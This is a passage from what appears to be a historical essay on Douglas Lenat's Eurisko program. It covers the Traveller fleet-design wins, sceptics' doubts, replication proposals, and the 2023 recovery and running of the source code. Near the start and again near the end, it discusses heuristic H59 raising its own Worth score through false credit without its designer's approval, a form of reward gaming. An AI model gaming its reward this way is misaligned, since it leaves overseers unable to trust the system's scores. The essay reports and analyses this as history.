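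Gladwell may have written what he did because Lenat had never played the game and so could hardly have told the program which fleet would win. But Lenat's starting fleet and the rewards he gave the program in the mornings steered the search, even if he had no particular strategy in mind.

Lenat's role in the fleet search matters more to the lesson about misspecified goals than the ships' armour does. People usually tell such stories to warn that a system may find an exploit that its designers neither want nor notice. Lenat read the search results almost every morning, recognised the value of some exploits that the program had missed, and took them to the tournament because he wanted to win. The fleets show that a search can find gaps in a set of rules, but they do not show that it escaped its designer's supervision. The heuristic H59 fits the warning better, because it gained its score without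 Lenat's approval and he could not at first explain it.

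## Replications and the recovered source code, 2009 to 2026

For about forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check the retellings against the program, so most of what anyone knew about Eurisko came from Lenat. According to White_Flame, other people at Stanford could use AM in the 1970s, but Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and avoided technical details in his papers. In later decades he told people who asked that he had no copy of either program.

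### Reasons for doubt

Some readers concluded that Lenat had exaggerated. The more careful sceptics accept that he won both tournaments and that a computer helped him. They argue that designing a fleet may have been a fairly simple search problem, and that Lenat was probably the only entrant who could use a research computer for hundreds of hours to work on it. If any simple search method would have won, the wins are weak evidence about heuristics that learn.

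Sceptics also point to anecdotes that do not fit the printed rules. Ships could fire only on the enemy, so a damaged ship could not have sunk itself. A fleet lost once it had no working weapons, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have forced a draw. It also seems odd that several players would travel to a tournament and then resign with little or no fighting.

The fleet list that the game's publisher printed in 1981 shows that the strange fleet existed, and Housman separately reports that asteroids and nuclear missiles won that year's tournaments. The list also supports a detail that sceptics question, the rule Lenat reported that a tenth of the fuel had to be in ships held back as tankers. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a player quotes the 1981 conditions from the TCS book, which require a fleet to be able to refuel from gas giants but do not mention the tanker rule. But if drop tanks count, the fleet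 met that rule with almost nothing to spare, which would be a strange coincidence if Lenat had made it up. The organisers probably added it, and they may have added other rules that never appeared in print.

The list also resolves the problem with the lifeboat by showing that the Wasps were armed. The only evidence for the resignations and the organisers' threat to end the tournaments is still Lenat's word. One sceptic says that the people who ran the tournaments disputed the threat, but does not quote any of them.

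None of this shows how much of the work the program did, but a colleague's account from shortly before the fleet search is more helpful. In *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), Russell Greiner, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a program that would help people in many fields build and then explore knowledge bases, which are organised collections of facts and methods. He writes that the user was still responsible for "almost all of the significant changes" to the system, though the team expected Eurisko to start improving itself soon.

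The file is dated 27 March 1981, shortly before Lenat counted over 300 machine-made heuristics about heuristics. Both statements can be true if most of those heuristics made little difference. Greiner was also writing about changes to Eurisko's own workings, so his remark does not establish who designed the ships three months later.

The overview also helps explain why outsiders found it hard to tell the working program from the plans for it. Greiner includes a long conversation, clearly labelled as imaginary, to show what the finished system would do. In it, Eurisko interviews a chip designer, compares chips with an earlier project in molecular genetics and recognises the word "stencil" from its knowledge of art.

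### Proposals to repeat the win

In 2009 a LessWrong user proposed writing a new version of Eurisko. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded the forum, worried that this could be dangerous. Another user, ChrisHallquist, later suggested a safer project in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*. The project was to try to design a winning fleet with existing methods, such as genetic programming, which breeds new candidates from the most successful earlier ones. ChrisHallquist suspected that Lenat's win revealed more about TCS than about Eurisko. If fleet design decided most battles, any program that simulated enough battles might find a good fleet. If the known methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something special.

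The test would be harder to interpret than this suggests. ChrisHallquist was a self-described novice programmer, so a failure might only mean that the new program was poor. Success on a modern computer also would not show that a simple method could have worked within Eurisko's 500 hours. A fairer test would limit the new program to about as many simulated battles as Eurisko ran, perhaps 10,000.

One commenter asked how anyone would recognise success, since players no longer seemed to hold the tournament and nobody had an archive of the entries. ChrisHallquist proposed comparing the new fleet with Lenat's. But a fleet very different from Lenat's might also beat twenty battleships, so it would be better to have the new fleet fight both Lenat's and a conventional one.

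Another commenter thought that automatic dice and record-keeping might explain much of Eurisko's success. When the board game Risk appeared on computers in the 1980s, people could play it much faster, which made it easier to see the value of controlling Australia early. Nobody in the discussion reported building a fleet designer.

Traveller players got a little further. One rebuilt the Eurisko class and confirmed that the ship was possible, but not that a search would find it. Testing that would require automating the battles. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a player describes a simulator written in Common Lisp, a later relative of the language Lenat used. It could represent fleets, choose targets and apply damage, but its programmer never finished the code for a full round of combat. Another player had assigned a team of undergraduates to write a simulator, but it was too difficult for them.

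The two main participants disagreed about how hard the rest would be. The simulator's author thought High Guard involved few decisions. Players chose which ships to put in the line and, if they had the initiative, the range. A program could choose targets by working out which loss would most reduce the enemy's fire in the next round.

The other player objected that an opponent could use decoys to make such a program waste its shots on cheap ships with slightly weaker defences than the important ones. A more serious problem was that the unfinished simulator put every armed ship in the line, where the Cisors would lose their meson guns before they could do much and the Quellers would be shot to pieces before any lifeboat appeared. A search that relied on this simulator would rate both designs as a waste of money. The player concluded that a genetic algorithm might evolve the main missile ship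 but probably not the whole fleet.

### How far ordinary search could get

The rules support the first half of that conclusion. If a damage total of 22 or more does nothing, the share of nuclear missile hits that have any effect falls steadily as armour increases:

| Armour | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits with any effect | 83% | 72% | 58% | 42% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

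Every point of armour helps, so a search that made one small change at a time and kept the improvements could easily get from 12 to 18. The harder step is from a metal hull, which cannot have more than 12, to an asteroid, which has no room for jump fuel. Switching to the asteroid first would make the design illegal, but the search could start by moving a metal ship's fuel into drop tanks, which would free 30 percent of the hull and be an improvement in itself. After that, the asteroid would work. Eurisko's heuristics may have found this route faster than random changes would have, but the route does not seem to require them.

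In *Eurisko and TCS*, petedavies attributes much of the fleet's success to Lanchester's law, a formula for combat that dates from the First World War. When every ship can aim at any enemy, a fleet's strength is the rate at which each ship destroys enemies multiplied by the square of the number of ships. In the first exchange that Lenat describes, each of his 75 Euriskos destroyed a fifteenth of a ship and each of the 20 battleships destroyed three quarters of one. This gives his fleet a strength of 375 and the enemy a strength of 300. The two would be equal with about 67 Euriskos, the same break-even point as in the round-by-round calculation for 1981.

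A player could have done this sum by hand, but estimating the two rates for a new design would have taken many dice rolls or a computer. A participant in the same thread recalled that the TCS book recommended an adding machine and suggested programming a home computer. Another doubted that any home computer of the time could have run tens of thousands of simulated battles and stored the results, since an Apple II had about 48 kilobytes of memory. Lenat's access to Xerox machines would therefore have been a large advantage with almost any search method.

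The best evidence that a skilled player could design a similar fleet is still the 1981 runner-up, who brought many armoured ships with no known help from a computer. A participant in *Eurisko and TCS* writes that most players have since reached much the same designs by trial and error, but those players could have seen Lenat's ship list.

The runner-up had none of Lenat's specialist ships, which a simple simulator would undervalue. Eurisko discovered the lifeboat because it could recognise a stalled battle and call it a draw. A simulator that stopped after a fixed number of rounds and counted the survivors would have scored that battle as a crushing defeat, since only one tiny ship was left. So an ordinary search could probably have found the main missile ship, but whether it would have found the lifeboat and its hunter depends on how well it simulated and scored battles. No ship list exists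 for the 1982 fleet, so a new program's results can't be compared with it.

### The files in the Stanford archive

On 24 November 2023, White_Flame was chatting with another enthusiast about Lenat's 1976 thesis. The thesis gives AM's location on a Stanford computer and lists the files to copy "if you want to steal AM". "AM" is useless as a search term, but White_Flame searched for the file names and found the files in SAILDART, a public archive of the Stanford AI Laboratory's files that Bruce Baumgart created and hosts.

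The archive contained Lenat's personal files from his Stanford years, which were no longer password-protected after his death in August 2023. They included AM, Eurisko and some files related to Traveller. The thesis made AM's files easy to identify, but Eurisko's were mixed with others. By 2 January 2024, White_Flame had roughly sorted and documented them.

A programmer called seveno4 then ran Eurisko in Medley Interlisp "with almost no changes". Lenat wrote the program in Interlisp, a version of Lisp, and Medley is a form of Interlisp that Xerox developed in the 1980s and volunteers have revived for modern computers since about 2018. The old code needed very little work, which suggests that its main parts had survived and rules out the most extreme suspicion, that there had never been a working program.

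Anyone can now run Lenat's code by following seveno4's instructions. The user compiles and loads a file called EUR, turns on a graphical display with the command "Snazzy" and starts the program by typing "(Eurisko)". An optional number from 0 to 100 controls how much the program prints, and pressing Control-D stops it. In November 2025 the project had 13 recorded changes and no packaged releases.

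### What a run does

The logs that Lenat saved in March 1981 give a good idea of what Eurisko did when it ran. On 20 March, Lenat set the printing level to 23 and started the program on mathematics. After finding perfect squares, it found 78 prime numbers, 200 even numbers and 200 odd numbers. It then turned to its own heuristics and slots.

Some of the program's work on itself was trivial. In the first 118 tasks it created nine new units, five of them variants of H1. One variant differed from H1 only in its short description, and another only in the verbosity level at which a message would print. In two more, the program replaced H1's name with that of a variant. Only the fifth narrowed the test for when the rule might apply. The program looked for uses of all five variants, but the log records none. Near the end, it went through 35 tasks in a row, turning to one unit after another, without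 reporting any result.

This is a small sample from one subject, three months before the tournament. Still, it shows how the program could produce hundreds of heuristics about heuristics while people made most of the important changes, as Greiner described. It also confirms Lenat's claim that Eurisko edited its own heuristics.

The same log records human help after task 118, when someone, presumably Lenat, interrupted the run and opened the code of H12 and H2 in an editor. Lenat's published account mentions reviews after about 12 hours of machine time, but during development he evidently stepped in whenever he wanted.

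### Which version survived?

Lenat and his colleagues worked on Eurisko for years, so the running code may not be the version that designed the fleets. The start-up message in both logs is dated February 1981, and Lenat's log of 24 March records 57 slots. The instructions for the port do not give a date for its code. If the code is from that spring, it predates the energy gun's unit, which Lenat created on 4 June, and could not have designed the winning fleet without additions.

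The fleet search also ran on Xerox machines, not on the laboratory's computer, so its files would be in SAILDART only if Lenat had copied them there. He did copy some work from elsewhere, since the first line of the 20 March log contains a directory name in another operating system's format. He also kept Housman's draft there in February 1982, so he was still saving Traveller material after the first tournament. That draft contains proposed rules and no Eurisko units.

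White_Flame put a question mark after "Traveller" in the announcement's title and did not describe the Traveller files. In 2024, Traveller players heard that the people restoring the program had promised to release its Traveller material later. This may mean they had found more than the draft, but the promise does not establish what the files contain.

| Part of the story | What the files show | What is still open |
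|---|---|---|
| Credit records | Tasks list the heuristics responsible, and H2's code looks up the creditors of new units | How the protected meta-level later guarded these lists |
| Worth | The program used it to set priorities and delete failures | How a heuristic gained Worth for a discovery |
| H59 | It does not appear in the first 118 tasks of 20 March | Whether its code survives elsewhere in the files |
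| Fleet-game units | Some files relate to Traveller; Housman's draft is one | Whether units such as EnergyGun survive |
| The 1982 fleet | No ship list has been identified | Whether one is among the Traveller files |

When Eurisko specialised a unit, it sometimes changed the unit's Worth directly. In all six cases in the opening parts of the two logs, it lowered the Worth. For example, a variant of Lenat's heuristic H1 got 535 instead of 711. Such a change is therefore unlikely to explain H59's Worth of 999. This indirect evidence is consistent with Lenat's explanation that H59 gained its score through false credit.

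Running the recovered program again would not necessarily recreate H59, because Eurisko made many of its choices at random. In the 20 March run it first changed H1's short description, in the 24 March run it first changed the full English text, and the two runs then produced different sets of variants. Repeating the fleet search would be harder, because the program would also need the fleet-game units and a record of which heuristics Lenat removed or rewarded each morning. With those, a computer a thousand times faster than Lenat's could do the original 500 hours of computing in half an hour.
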